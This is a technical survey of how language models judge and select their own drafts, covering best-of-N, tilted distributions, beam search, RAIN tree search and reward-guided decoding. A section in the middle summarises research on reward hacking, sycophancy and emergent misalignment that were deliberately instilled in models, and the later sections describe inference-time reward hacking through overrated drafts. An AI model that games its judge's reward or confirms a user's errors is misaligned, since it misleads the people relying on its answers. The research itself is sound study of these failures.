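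Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish computational, factual and aesthetic gaps. Computational gaps have the clearest explanation. Filling in a large Sudoku can take exponentially many steps, while checking a filled grid means reading each row, column and box once. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found the largest gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics. Gains were smaller for matrix multiplication, where checking is not so much easier than solving, and for questions of general or scientific knowledge, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as writing one.

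The studies seem to conflict on factual recall. Song and colleagues also found that most models could not improve themselves on it, but Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was much better at judging basketball scores from around 2013 than at recalling them. It gave the right score 50 per cent of the time, accepted true scores 80 per cent of the time and rejected false ones 88 per cent of the time. According to the filter formula, using those judgements to filter its answers would raise accuracy from 50 to 87 per cent.

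The explanation is probably where the wrong answers came from. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false scores themselves. A model's own wrong answers are plausible enough that it wrote them, so f is likely to be higher than 12 per cent when the model judges those. The Davidson result also depends on how well the training data covered a fact. In controlled experiments with invented facts, open models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it, and the gap closed once they had seen it often enough, so there is little to gain for facts that are very obscure or very well known. When facts changed, models trained on the update gave the new answer but still accepted the old one, and such a judge can't tell a current draft from an outdated one.

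There is no objective measure of style, persuasiveness or beauty. Davidson and colleagues note that models can prefer a stronger model's text to their own without being able to match it, which suggests that they judge writing better than they produce it, but a developer needs readers' judgements to measure how much better.

Among the older models that Song and colleagues tested, those that produced better answers also tended to be better at judging their own answers. The smallest models, including Llama-2 7B, solved some mathematics problems but gained nothing from using their own scores, under nearly every way of asking for a score. With suitable judge prompts, models pre-trained with more computation achieved a larger share of the possible improvement.

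Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found that newer models gained less from judging their own answers than from having another model judge them, and that models trained to reason gained almost nothing from self-judgement. One likely cause is that these reasoning models already check their work as they write, so a second check by the same model finds little that the first one missed. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's answers and 73 per cent of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 or 2 per cent for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

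Training a model to write better answers doesn't reliably improve its judgement either. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, rewarding correct solutions, then had them judge another model's solutions. Judging accuracy changed by +0.4 points for the 1.5B model, −4.6 for the 3B and +4.4 for the 7B. When they instead rewarded correct verdicts on the model's own solutions, judging accuracy rose by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points. These models also solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them. This training needs known correct answers, so it falls outside the method described here. Still, the results mean that a developer who upgrades to a generator with better benchmark scores should test the judge again.

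### Mistakes that the writer and the judge share

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own writing, or writing like it, higher than it deserves. This matters less when a model judges only its own drafts because, as with label bias, an equal bonus for every draft leaves the ranking unchanged. Self-preference can still distort the ranking if it favours the drafts most typical of the model over better but unusual ones.

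Lu and colleagues studied a related effect across pairs of different models. They measured how similar two models' solutions were by converting them to vectors and comparing the vectors' directions. The judge accepted wrong answers more often when the solutions were more similar. This is a correlation, and similar models probably also lack the same knowledge, so shared gaps in knowledge may explain the effect more than a bias towards a familiar style does.

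Shared mistakes are the more serious problem. If a model has wrongly learned that the fridge dries bread out, it will write this in many drafts and then approve it when judging them. Both errors come from the same mistake in what it learned, so its judgement fails on the same questions as its writing.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often models accept their own wrong answers to questions about medical images. Six open models of up to about 8 billion parameters answered questions from five datasets, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the judges accepted 71.0 per cent of wrong answers. To find out whether the judges were lenient towards all errors or especially towards their own, Jin and colleagues had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. They then adjusted for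 how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. All six judges accepted their own errors more readily, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At those ratios, a judge that accepts 60 per cent of comparable errors by other models would accept 78 to 93 per cent of its own.

An obvious remedy is to have the judge solve the problem again without seeing the draft. In Zhou's experiments, described earlier, committing to an answer first nearly eliminated false acceptances. It reduced them much less in Jin and colleagues' tests, because in 79.0 per cent of cases the model gave the same wrong answer again or a compatible one. The remedy presumably needs a judge that can solve the problem, and a model judging its own genuine mistakes often can't.

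Asking a narrower question worked somewhat better. When a second attempt disagreed with the draft, Jin and colleagues had the model name the smallest visible difference between the two answers, such as which side of the body a finding was on. The model then looked for that one feature without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9 per cent of false acceptances and 12.1 per cent of correct ones. Because it also removes good drafts, it helps most when many accepted drafts are wrong. Images may be an unusually hard case, and the models were small, so 71 per cent is not a figure to expect from a large model judging text. The dependence on who made the error probably applies more generally, since Lu and colleagues found the same tendency with text.

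### What the model can gain from its own probabilities

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model can improve by judging itself, even though it receives no new facts, because it already contains good answers that it seldom writes. Finding the most likely answer is computationally hard in the worst case, because there are astronomically many candidates, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy. The model can therefore get closer to the most likely answer by computing the probabilities of candidate answers and selecting among them. They call this sharpening, meaning that probability moves towards the answers the model itself scores highly.

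The account is most exact when the score is the log-probability of the answer. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, look for the distribution that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the model's original one, π. For any reward r, the best distribution is proportional to π(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Setting r(y) = log π(y) turns the second factor into π(y)^(1/β), so the result is

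π_α(y) = π(y)^α / Σ π(y′)^α, with α = 1 + 1/β.

This is the model's own distribution raised to a power, α. Suppose a model gives the drying-out explanation of stale bread a probability of .5, the starch explanation .3 and some other answer .2. With β = 1/3, α is 4, and the probabilities become .87, .11 and .02. The ranking stays the same, but the leading answer now gets most of the probability. The starch explanation is correct, so accuracy falls from 30 to 11 per cent. If the model had given the starch explanation .5 and the drying-out explanation .3, accuracy would have risen from 50 to 87 per cent.

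Tomihari and Sato also prove that sharpening helps when the model's more likely answers tend to be its better ones. As α increases, true quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance of true quality and log-probability under the current distribution. This is the same condition as at the start of the section, with log-probability as the judge.

For mathematics, a model's own judgements are often worth using. In Huang and colleagues' tests on six tasks with seven models, picking the most probable of 50 answers often beat greedy decoding. Tomihari and Sato tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 competition problems. Ordinary sampling got 50.8 per cent right, and sampling from an approximation of the power distribution with α = 4 got 71.4 per cent. In a control run with random weights, the same procedure raised the log-probability of the answers, but accuracy stayed at zero.

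A baseline that needs less compute did nearly as well. Picking the most likely of several ordinary samples gave 68.0 per cent, and a single sample at a temperature of 0.25 gave 68.3. A developer who plans to select drafts by log-probability should try a lower temperature first, since it needs no extra drafts.

The guarantees Fu and colleagues proved for repeated self-rewarding training have the same limit. The bound on failure shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, but a confident wrong answer still counts as a success.

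The power formula doesn't apply to scores from a judge prompt, which can lead the model to use knowledge it didn't use when writing. But the model can still only draw on what it has already learned.

### Whether selection can entrench a fault

If the judge shares a fault with the writer, selection could make the fault more common. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested whether training has this effect. They took seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and deliberately gave them one of four faults: reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in a task), emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad examples), reliance on misleading cues, or sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem). They then trained the models further with seven methods that reward agreement with the model's own outputs or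 internal states, and measured the fault again. The study included 602 runs.

The training usually reduced emergent misalignment (in 72 per cent of runs) and reward hacking (in 63 per cent). It had no consistent effect on reliance on misleading cues, which decreased in 50 per cent. Sycophancy usually became worse, and decreased in only 25 per cent of 174 runs. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it is a stable habit that looks much the same in every draft, while reward hacking takes many forms that seldom match. Sycophancy increased mainly in base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. In the Llama models, it rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions and hardly changed in the instruction-tuned ones.

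Part of this carries over to frozen weights, because Africa and Mani's proof involves no training. They prove that if the chance of a fault rises with a draft's score, picking the highest-scoring of k drafts makes the fault more frequent, and more so as k grows. If the chance falls with the score, selection makes the fault less frequent. In the filter formula, the harmful case is f > t. Suppose half the drafts agree with a user's mistake, and the judge passes 60 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the honest ones. Then two thirds of the accepted drafts are sycophantic.

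The measured effects carry over less well to decoding. In most of the cases that Africa and Mani examined, the score had little relation to the fault, so selection alone could not explain the changes. They attribute most of the changes to fine-tuning on the model's own text, which doesn't happen at decoding time. Sycophancy may be an exception. Training on a single unselected answer changed it by only −0.7 points, while picking the most confident of three answers raised it by 4.2 points and having the model revise its draft raised it by 7.8. But none of the methods in the main experiment had the model rate several drafts with a judge prompt and keep the best. In the method labelled "self-rewarding", the model wrote a single answer and put its score in front. Even with frozen weights, a bad preference can build up within a long answer, because each chosen segment becomes part of the prefix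 for the next one.

### A test before use

A developer can check most of this with a few hundred labelled drafts. The drafts should come from the generator the program will use, at the same temperature and on typical questions, because a judge's accuracy on other models' mistakes is a poor guide to its accuracy on its own mistakes. If the program will score segments, the sample should be segments too. Someone labels each draft good or bad without seeing the scores, and the developer then computes p, t, f and the gain. As Lu and colleagues point out, one round of judging is enough, so the developer doesn't need to run the whole selection procedure.

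A small sample gives only a rough estimate of t − f. With 100 good and 100 bad drafts, and t and f near 0.8 and 0.2, the 95 per cent interval is about ±0.11, and it is wider if many drafts answer the same question. That is precise enough to tell a useful judge from a useless one, but not to choose between two similar judge prompts. Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who combine many judges, used labels for only 1 per cent of their test questions, mainly to estimate how often drafts were correct. When they also used those few labels to fit the judges' weights, accuracy was 20.1 points lower than when they used all the labels.

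The results should also be split by difficulty, conveniently measured by the share of good drafts per question, because pooled figures can make a useless judge look good. For example, a judge might accept 80 per cent of drafts on easy questions and 30 per cent on hard ones, whatever their quality. If 90 per cent of drafts are good on easy questions and 30 per cent on hard ones, with equally many drafts in each group, the pooled t is 0.68 and f is 0.36, which looks like a real ability. But the program chooses among drafts of the same question, and there this judge does no better than chance. A better measure is how often a good draft outscores a bad draft of the same question, counting ties as half, where 50 per cent means that selection is worthless.

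Scores are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that about 80 per cent of the drafts scored 0.8 are good. To check this, the developer sorts the drafts into five or ten groups by score and computes the share of good ones in each. Picking the best draft only requires that this share rise with the score, but stopping at a threshold or telling a user how reliable an answer is requires calibrated scores. The highest group needs the closest check, because best-of-N selects from it. If the share of good drafts drops in that group, a larger N will make the answers worse.

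The last check is to word the judge prompt in three or four equivalent ways and count how often the model picks the same draft. Frequent disagreement suggests that the scores depend more on the wording than on the drafts, and averaging over the versions may then help. Agreement is weaker evidence, since a model with a false belief about bread will probably apply it under every wording. Running a judge from a different model family once on the labelled sample can reveal this problem. If that judge rejects many bad drafts that the generator accepts, the generator is probably repeating its own mistakes, and rewording the prompt is unlikely to fix them.

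## How the score steers generation

A program can rely on the judge's scores to any degree, from ignoring them and returning the first draft to searching for the highest-scoring answer the generator could write. Most methods fall between these extremes, and this compromise has a standard mathematical form.

### The target

Let π(y) be the probability that the generator writes answer y to a given question, and r(y) the judge's score for it. The target is

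π*(y) = π(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the distribution from the previous section that maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the generator. People often call it the tilted distribution.

The constant β sets how much a higher score counts against the generator's own habits. If one answer scores β higher than another, the tilt multiplies its odds against the other by e, about 2.7. A large β changes little, and as β approaches zero all the probability moves to the highest-scoring answer. Suppose the generator can open its answer about stale bread in three ways, and the judge scores them from 0 to 1:

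| Opening sentence | Score | Generator | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold makes the starch recrystallise | 1.0 | .30 | .44 | .81 | .99 |
| The fridge dries the bread out | 0.5 | .50 | .45 | .18 | .01 |
| Bread has a long history | 0.0 | .20 | .11 | .01 | .00 |

With β = 0.25, the average score rises from 0.55 to 0.90, and the KL divergence from the generator is 0.59 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Subtracting the penalty from the average score gives 0.90 − 0.25 × 0.59 = 0.75. Always returning the starch sentence would raise the average score to 1.0, but the divergence would be 1.20 nats, so the score after the penalty would be only 0.70.

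β has the same units as the score. A developer who replaces a scale from 0 to 1 with one from 0 to 100 has to multiply β by 100 to get the same steering.

No program can sample from this target exactly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens. Working token by token doesn't avoid the problem, because the right probability for the next token depends on a sum over every possible continuation, as Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Practical methods therefore approximate the target with a limited number of drafts.

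### Best-of-N

The simplest approximation is best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N independent drafts. In the example, it returns the starch sentence whenever at least one draft contains it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7^N. That is 76 per cent for N = 4 and 94 per cent for N = 8. With N = 4, the three sentences have probabilities of .76, .24 and .00, which is close to the column for β = 0.25. Increasing N therefore has much the same effect as decreasing β.

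Soft best-of-N uses both settings, N and β. The program draws N drafts as before, then picks one at random with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). It doesn't multiply by π because the drafts already come from π. If the three drafts contain each sentence once and β = 0.25, it returns the starch sentence 87 per cent of the time. As N grows, the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution.

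Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, a version with a single setting, in which the program sets N to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is almost ideal, diverging from the generator by at most 0.007 nats more than the tilted distribution with the same average score.

Best-of-N scores only finished answers, so it avoids the difficulty of scoring prefixes. But the generator has to produce a whole good answer by chance. Suppose an answer has ten sentences and each is independently right half the time. Only one draft in 1,024 is right throughout, so even with a perfect judge, picking the best of four drafts gives a fully right answer only 0.4 per cent of the time. If the program instead draws four candidates for each sentence and keeps a right one whenever there is one, the whole answer is right 52 per cent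 of the time, for about the same amount of generated text.

### Beam search over reasoning steps

Keeping only the best candidate for each sentence can go wrong if the judge makes an early mistake. Beam search keeps several partial answers, called beams, and extends all of them.

Xie and colleagues extended each beam by one reasoning step at a time. For each of k beams, the generator writes n candidates for the next step. The judge gives each candidate a confidence C, which is the probability of the letter A described earlier. The program then scores each of the nk extended beams by

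E = product over steps of P(step)^λ · C(step)^(1−λ),

where P(step) is the probability that the generator gave to the step and λ sets the balance between the two. Xie and colleagues used λ = 0.5.

Suppose one candidate has P = .2 and C = .72, and another has P = .3 and C = .55. With λ = 0.5, their scores are √(.2 × .72) = .38 and √(.3 × .55) = .41. The second has the higher score, although the judge rated the first one better.

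The program then samples k beams without replacement, with probabilities proportional to exp(E/τ), where τ is a temperature. If it keeps only one of these two candidates, it keeps the second 57 per cent of the time at τ = 0.1 and 94 per cent at τ = 0.01. The randomness keeps the beams varied, which helps if the program ends by taking a majority vote among their answers. Xie and colleagues also lowered τ after each step. This makes sense because E is a product of numbers below one, so the differences between beams shrink as the answers get longer, and at a fixed temperature the choice would become increasingly random.

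The score is closely related to the tilted distribution. Raising E to the power 1/λ leaves the ranking unchanged and gives P · C^((1−λ)/λ). This is the numerator of the tilted distribution with log C as the reward and β = λ/(1 − λ), so λ = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1. However, the search looks for high values of this product instead of sampling in proportion to it. The generator's probabilities also count twice, because likely steps are drawn more often and then score higher.

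Xie and colleagues tested the method on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and on Llama-2 13B. For mathematics, the model wrote its steps as a Python program, which a computer then ran. For commonsense questions, they used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning in ordinary sentences before answering.

| Test | Model | Without self-judgement | With beam search |
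|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), one chain | Codex | 72.0% | 80.2% |
| GSM8K, vote over several chains | Codex | 80.4% | 85.5% |
| AQuA (algebra), vote over several chains | Codex | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| StrategyQA (commonsense), one chain | Codex | 73.2% | 77.2% |
| CommonsenseQA, one chain | Codex | 77.9% | 78.6% |
| GSM8K, several chains | Llama-2 13B | 41.8% | 46.1% |
| StrategyQA, several chains | Llama-2 13B | 71.0% | 70.6% |
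| CommonsenseQA, several chains | Llama-2 13B | 74.4% | 74.0% |

The Llama-2 rows are the fairer comparison because both methods used about the same number of tokens, whereas with Codex, beam search used far more. With Llama-2, beam search still helped with mathematics, but it scored 0.4 points lower than ordinary chain-of-thought on both commonsense tests. The judging brought no benefit on those two tests, though the differences are too small to conclude that it did harm.

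Xie and colleagues attribute this partly to the length of the reasoning, since longer solutions offer more chances to stop an error from spreading. On GSM8K with Codex, the gain rose from 5.5 points for solutions with fewer than seven steps to 9.8 points for those with nine or more. On StrategyQA, it was under half a point for chains of fewer than five steps and 3.4 points for longer ones.

The judge was also worse at commonsense questions, where its confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers. One question was whether Freya is a combination of Athena and Aphrodite. The model reasoned that Freya is Norse and the other two are Greek, and answered no. These facts are true, and the judge gave the steps high scores, but the expected answer was yes, because Freya is a goddess of both war and love. In a mathematics example, the judge gave a correct program low scores because of its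 variable names.

Both parts of the score contribute to accuracy. When Xie and colleagues used only P or only C on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 80.2 per cent to 77.1 with one and 74.5 with the other. It isn't certain which figure is for P and which is for C, because the paper's text and formula define λ in opposite ways.

### Tree search that can go back

Beam search never returns to a candidate it has dropped. RAIN, a method from Li and colleagues, can look ahead along one continuation, return to the starting point and try another before adding anything to the answer.

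The search builds a tree. The root is the text written so far, and each branch adds a short run of tokens. The program records three numbers for each candidate: the probability p that the generator gave it, its value v, which is the average score of the texts explored through it, and the number of visits n. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Starting at the root, choose the candidate with the highest v + c·u, and continue down the tree in the same way until reaching a candidate that has no continuations yet. The exploration term is u = p · √(total visits to all the candidates at that point) / (1 + n), and Li and colleagues set c = 2.
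2. Have the judge score the text up to that point, from −1 for harmful to +1 for harmless.
3. Update v and n for every candidate along the path.
4. Have the generator write several continuations of the last candidate, then return to the root.

The exploration term is large for candidates to which the generator assigns a high probability and which the search has rarely visited. Without this term, the program might keep choosing the first acceptable candidate and never try a better one.

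For example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the generator offers two openings, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3. At the start every v and n is zero, so the program chooses the more likely opening. The judge scores it −1. In the second round, the program computes −1 + 2 × (0.6 × 1 / 2) = −0.40 for that opening and 0 + 2 × (0.3 × 1 / 1) = 0.60 for the other. It therefore tries the other opening, which the judge scores +1.

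| Opening | p | v, n after round 1 | Selection score, round 2 | v, n after round 2 | Selection score, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "First, find" | .6 | −1, 1 | −0.40 | −1, 1 | −0.15 |
| "Ask them" | .3 | 0, 0 | 0.60 | +1, 1 | 1.42 |

In the third round the program chooses "Ask them" again and explores what could follow it. If a continuation is harmful, the average for "Ask them" falls and the program may go back to the other opening. The search runs for a minimum number of rounds, then stops once the most-visited opening has a high enough value or the search reaches a maximum number of rounds. The program permanently adds the most-visited opening to the answer and starts a new search from there. Choosing by visits is safer than choosing by value, because a single lucky score can give a candidate a high value, but it gets many visits only if it keeps scoring well.

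When RAIN scores a candidate, it also gives that score, at a reduced weight, to alternatives with a similar meaning. A small separate model, Sentence-BERT, measures the similarity. With Li and colleagues' settings, the score counts as a tenth of a visit for an alternative with a similarity of 0.5. If all the candidates at some point are alike and score badly, RAIN has the generator produce another one.

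On questions designed to provoke harmful answers, RAIN raised LLaMA 30B's share of harmless answers from 82.2 to 97.0 per cent, and the answers stayed about as helpful. The gain for LLaMA 7B was much smaller, from 64.4 to 69.3 per cent, and small models lost a little helpfulness. Even this gain at 7B is surprising, because the model judged harm little better than chance, and picking the answer it scored highest out of 500 had brought no improvement. One possible reason is that RAIN averages scores over many continuations, which can make a weak signal reliable enough to use if the errors are partly independent.

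The 7B models did much better when the standard was easier to judge. When Li and colleagues asked for positive film reviews, RAIN raised the share of positive ones from 62.1 to 82.1 per cent for LLaMA 7B and from 64.4 to 89.1 per cent for Vicuna 7B, a version of LLaMA trained on conversations. On questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama-2-chat 13B's share of truthful answers rose from 69.2 to 74.1 per cent. Ten human raters confirmed the safety gain for LLaMA-2 13B, judging 96.6 per cent of its answers harmless with RAIN and 89.5 per cent without it.

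Li and colleagues removed parts of the method one after another and measured how often an automated attack made Llama-2-chat 13B produce harmful text. The attack succeeded 19 per cent of the time against full RAIN. The rate rose to 22 per cent when they stopped sharing scores between similar candidates, 25 per cent when they also stopped adding candidates, and 27 per cent when they also set c to zero, so each part helps a little. The attack was not designed with RAIN in mind, so these figures don't show how RAIN would do against an attacker who knew about it.

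### Reweighting single tokens

The smallest possible segment is one token. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applies the rule from the first section to the k most likely next tokens, adding w times the reward to the generator's score for each. The reward is the reward model's score for the text so far with that token added. The program then takes the highest-scoring token or samples one. *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, or RAD, uses almost the same rule. It adds β times the reward to the logits of the top k tokens and applies the softmax, which multiplies each token's probability by exp(β·reward) before rescaling. RAD's β therefore sets the strength of the reward, as w does, and is the inverse of the β in the tilted distribution.

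Suppose the text so far is "Bread goes stale in the fridge because the", and the model gives the next tokens "fridge", "starch" and "cold" probabilities of .5, .3 and .2. If their rewards are .3, .8 and .6 and RAD's β is 3, their new probabilities are .21, .58 and .21.

This method needs k scores for every token it generates, so it suits a small reward model better than a long judge prompt. Khanov and colleagues trained their reward model on human preferences and used it to steer a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Average reward was 19.56 per cent higher than with greedy decoding. That is weak evidence by itself, because the same reward model steered and graded the text. But GPT-4 also rated the steered answers as better or equal in 64.33 per cent of comparisons. Scoring 40 candidate tokens at each step was hardly better than scoring 10.

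As Khanov and colleagues increased w, the average reward rose and then fell, even though a larger w gives more weight to the same reward they measured. They suggest that strong steering favours tokens that make the prefix score well at each step, even if those tokens lead to a worse answer.

Prefix scores from such a reward model are also unreliable. *ARGS* uses a model trained on pairs of complete answers, and the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on their scores, so training does not directly constrain the score of a partial answer. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that such a model may give prefixes arbitrary scores. Two reward models can rank every finished answer identically and still rank the possible next tokens completely differently. A model that gave every unfinished answer the same score would have an equally low loss and would not steer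 generation at all.

The tilted distribution shows what the right score would be. Adding up its probabilities over all the ways to finish a prefix gives

V(prefix) = β · log(average of exp(r/β) over the generator's continuations),

and the program should multiply each token's probability by exp(V/β) for the prefix that ends in that token. In the example from the section on scoring, a prefix led to a rating of 5 with probability .6 and a rating of 2 otherwise. With a very large β, V is the ordinary average, 3.8. With β = 1 it is 4.5, and as β approaches zero it approaches 5, the best rating the prefix can still reach. The harder the program steers later on, the more a prefix's best continuations count.

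Researchers have tried several ways of training a model to score prefixes:

- RAD trains its small model on every prefix of each text, with the whole text's label as the target and more weight on longer prefixes. This teaches the average outcome, though for texts like those in the training data, which the generator may not resemble.
- *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* trains on pairs of prefixes and assumes that the prefix of a preferred answer is itself the better one. This often fails, since a good answer and a bad one can begin equally well.
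- *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) trains the score of a prefix to equal that of its best possible completion, which is the right value for very strong steering.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* compared several methods in 2026 on two 3-billion-parameter models. When separate reward models graded the answers, best-of-N gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that don't change the model's weights. All the token-level methods were less helpful than the unsteered model. When GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, the strongest token-level method used a model trained to predict the average future reward of a prefix, while *ARGS* still did poorly. These results favour scoring complete answers unless a developer has a scorer trained for prefixes.

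### When stronger selection makes answers worse

All of these methods can select too hard. For best-of-N, there is a simple formula for how far the returned answer moves from the generator's ordinary output. Rank the generator's possible answers by score, and let u be the share that score lower than the one returned. For a single draft, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is N·u^(N−1), and the KL divergence between the two is

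log N + (N − 1) · (average of log u) = log N − (N − 1)/N,

because the average of log u is −1/N. This comes to 0.64 nats for N = 4, about 1.84 for N = 16 and 5.93 for N = 1,024. At 1.84 nats, the method returns its typical choice about six times as often as the generator would write it.

The formula assumes that no two answers have the same score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can be lower and stop growing. With the three opening sentences above, the divergence can never exceed 1.20 nats, because the most the method can do is return the starch sentence every time.

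Selection favours answers that are good, but also answers that the judge overrates. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Suppose 69 per cent of drafts are poor and score 0, 30 per cent are correct and score 0.8, and 1 per cent are false but so convincing that they score 1. Best-of-N returns a correct answer if at least one draft is correct and none is convincingly false, which has a probability of

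0.99^N − 0.69^N.

This is 30 per cent for a single draft. It rises to 88 per cent at N = 10, then falls to 85 per cent at N = 16, 53 per cent at N = 64 and 8 per cent at N = 256. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score would never notice the decline.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that true quality, plotted against N, has at most one peak or dip, which would make the best N easy to find. The theorem seems to need a further condition. If one draft in 100,000 were correct and outscored all the others, accuracy in this example would fall after N = 10 and rise again at very large N. A single peak is still to be expected at realistic values of N.

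In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B write up to 512 answers to each GSM8K problem and used a small general-purpose reward model to choose among them. Accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent with 512 answers. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent.

Their remedy was to distrust high scores for unusual answers. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal state on typical answers from the generator. Its predictions are worse for answers unlike those it was trained on, so they subtracted a multiple of its squared error from the score. With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K was still 81.1 per cent at N = 512. Choosing by the penalty alone gave 80.3 per cent. On the harder reasoning tasks, the penalty alone gave 22.1 per cent, while reward and penalty together gave 11.0. Most of the benefit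 seems to have come from preferring typical answers, which is similar to picking the most probable draft.

Soft best-of-N is simpler, and no single overrated draft decides the result. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, in a setting where the verifier predicted the robot's movements wrongly. Moderate randomness in the choice raised the share of tasks completed safely from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. When a program always picks the draft with the top score, its choice can change once the errors exceed half the gap between the best two drafts. If two drafts score 7.6 and 7.4, errors of just over 0.1 in opposite directions can reverse their order. When the program samples with a softmax, the same errors only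 slightly change each draft's probability of being chosen.

The right amount of caution can also depend on the question. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) compare two ways of weighting drafts. Exponential weights, as in soft best-of-N, strongly favour the top-scoring drafts. Linear weights grow only in proportion to the score, so they guard better against overrated drafts but miss some excellent ones. In their analysis, exponential weights work better when high scores are rare, and linear weights work better when many drafts score close to the maximum.

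Their method, Best-of-Tails, decides this separately for each question. It scales the scores to between 0 and 1, sorts them from the highest down and looks at the top K, where K is about √N:

κ = average over the top K of log[(1 − score of draft K+1) / (1 − score of the draft)].

A large κ means that many drafts lie near the maximum. The program then computes

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), weight = [1 + (α − 1)·r/β]^(1/(α−1)),

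where κ₀ is a typical value of κ, such as the median over many questions. Finally, it samples a draft in proportion to the weights. As α approaches 1, the weights become exponential, and at α = 2 they are linear. With β = 0.1, a draft that scores 0.9 is 55 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.5 under exponential weights, but only 1.7 times as likely under linear ones.

For example, let κ₀ = 0.1 and K = 4. If the top five scores are .95, .90, .90, .80 and .60, then κ is 1.39 and α is 1.93. If they are .32, .31, .31, .30 and .29, then κ is 0.03 and α is 1.22, so the program favours the top scores more strongly than in the first case.

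Hsu and colleagues tested values of N up to 1,024 on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. With best-of-N and soft best-of-N, accuracy typically rose and then fell as N grew. With linear weights it levelled off early, while Best-of-Tails reached a higher accuracy and did not fall afterwards. But the estimate of κ is noisy when N is below 50, and few developers will want a model to generate and judge 50 drafts per answer. The formula also breaks down when several drafts get the maximum score, as can happen with a lenient judge. For small N, soft best-of-N is more practical.

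These remedies address rare drafts that score higher than they deserve. They don't help with mistakes that the generator and the judge share, which are typical of the generator and score well.

### Choosing the segments, the number of candidates and the strength

Shorter segments let the program correct mistakes earlier, but they make selection much stronger because the divergences of successive choices add up. Choosing the best of 4 candidates for each of ten sentences can move the answer up to 10 × 0.64 = 6.4 nats from the generator, which is more than best-of-1,024. The program generates only about as much text as for best-of-4, so a developer may not realise how strong the selection is. Fewer, longer segments are safer when the judge is unreliable.

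A search can sample more candidates for some parts of an answer than for others. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) divided answers into blocks of equal length and kept the best candidate for each block. They compared an even split, such as 3 candidates for each of four blocks, with schedules that put most of the candidates at the beginning, such as 6, 3, 2 and 1, or at the end. Putting most of them at the beginning worked best, and it beat best-of-N with the same computation in 31 of 32 combinations of eight models and four tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B on questions about helpfulness and harm, for example, GPT-4.1 preferred the steered answer to the ordinary one 78.0 per cent of the time, against 68.7 per cent for best-of-N. The best schedules roughly halved the number of candidates from each block to the next.

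Early choices matter more because the candidates differ more. The variance of the scores fell by nearly 46 per cent from the first block to the second and by over 75 per cent by the fourth. Once an answer has begun with a refusal or a particular method, most continuations stick to it. However, Quamar and colleagues also found that scores for early blocks predicted the final score least well. Extra candidates at the start therefore help only if the judge scores promising openings above poor ones. Concentrating candidates at the start may also be wrong for a story whose quality depends on the ending.

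A developer can choose N from a single set of labelled drafts, without running the method separately for each value. Suppose there are M drafts for a question, sorted from the lowest score to the highest. The chance that draft i is the winner among N drafts picked at random from the set is

C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up these chances for the good drafts gives the expected accuracy of best-of-N. With 16 labelled drafts for each of 30 questions, a developer can draw the whole curve up to N = 16 from 480 labels. If it flattens at 4, more drafts are a waste, and if it falls after 8, they do harm. A set of 16 says nothing about N = 100, where a rare kind of overrated draft might first appear.

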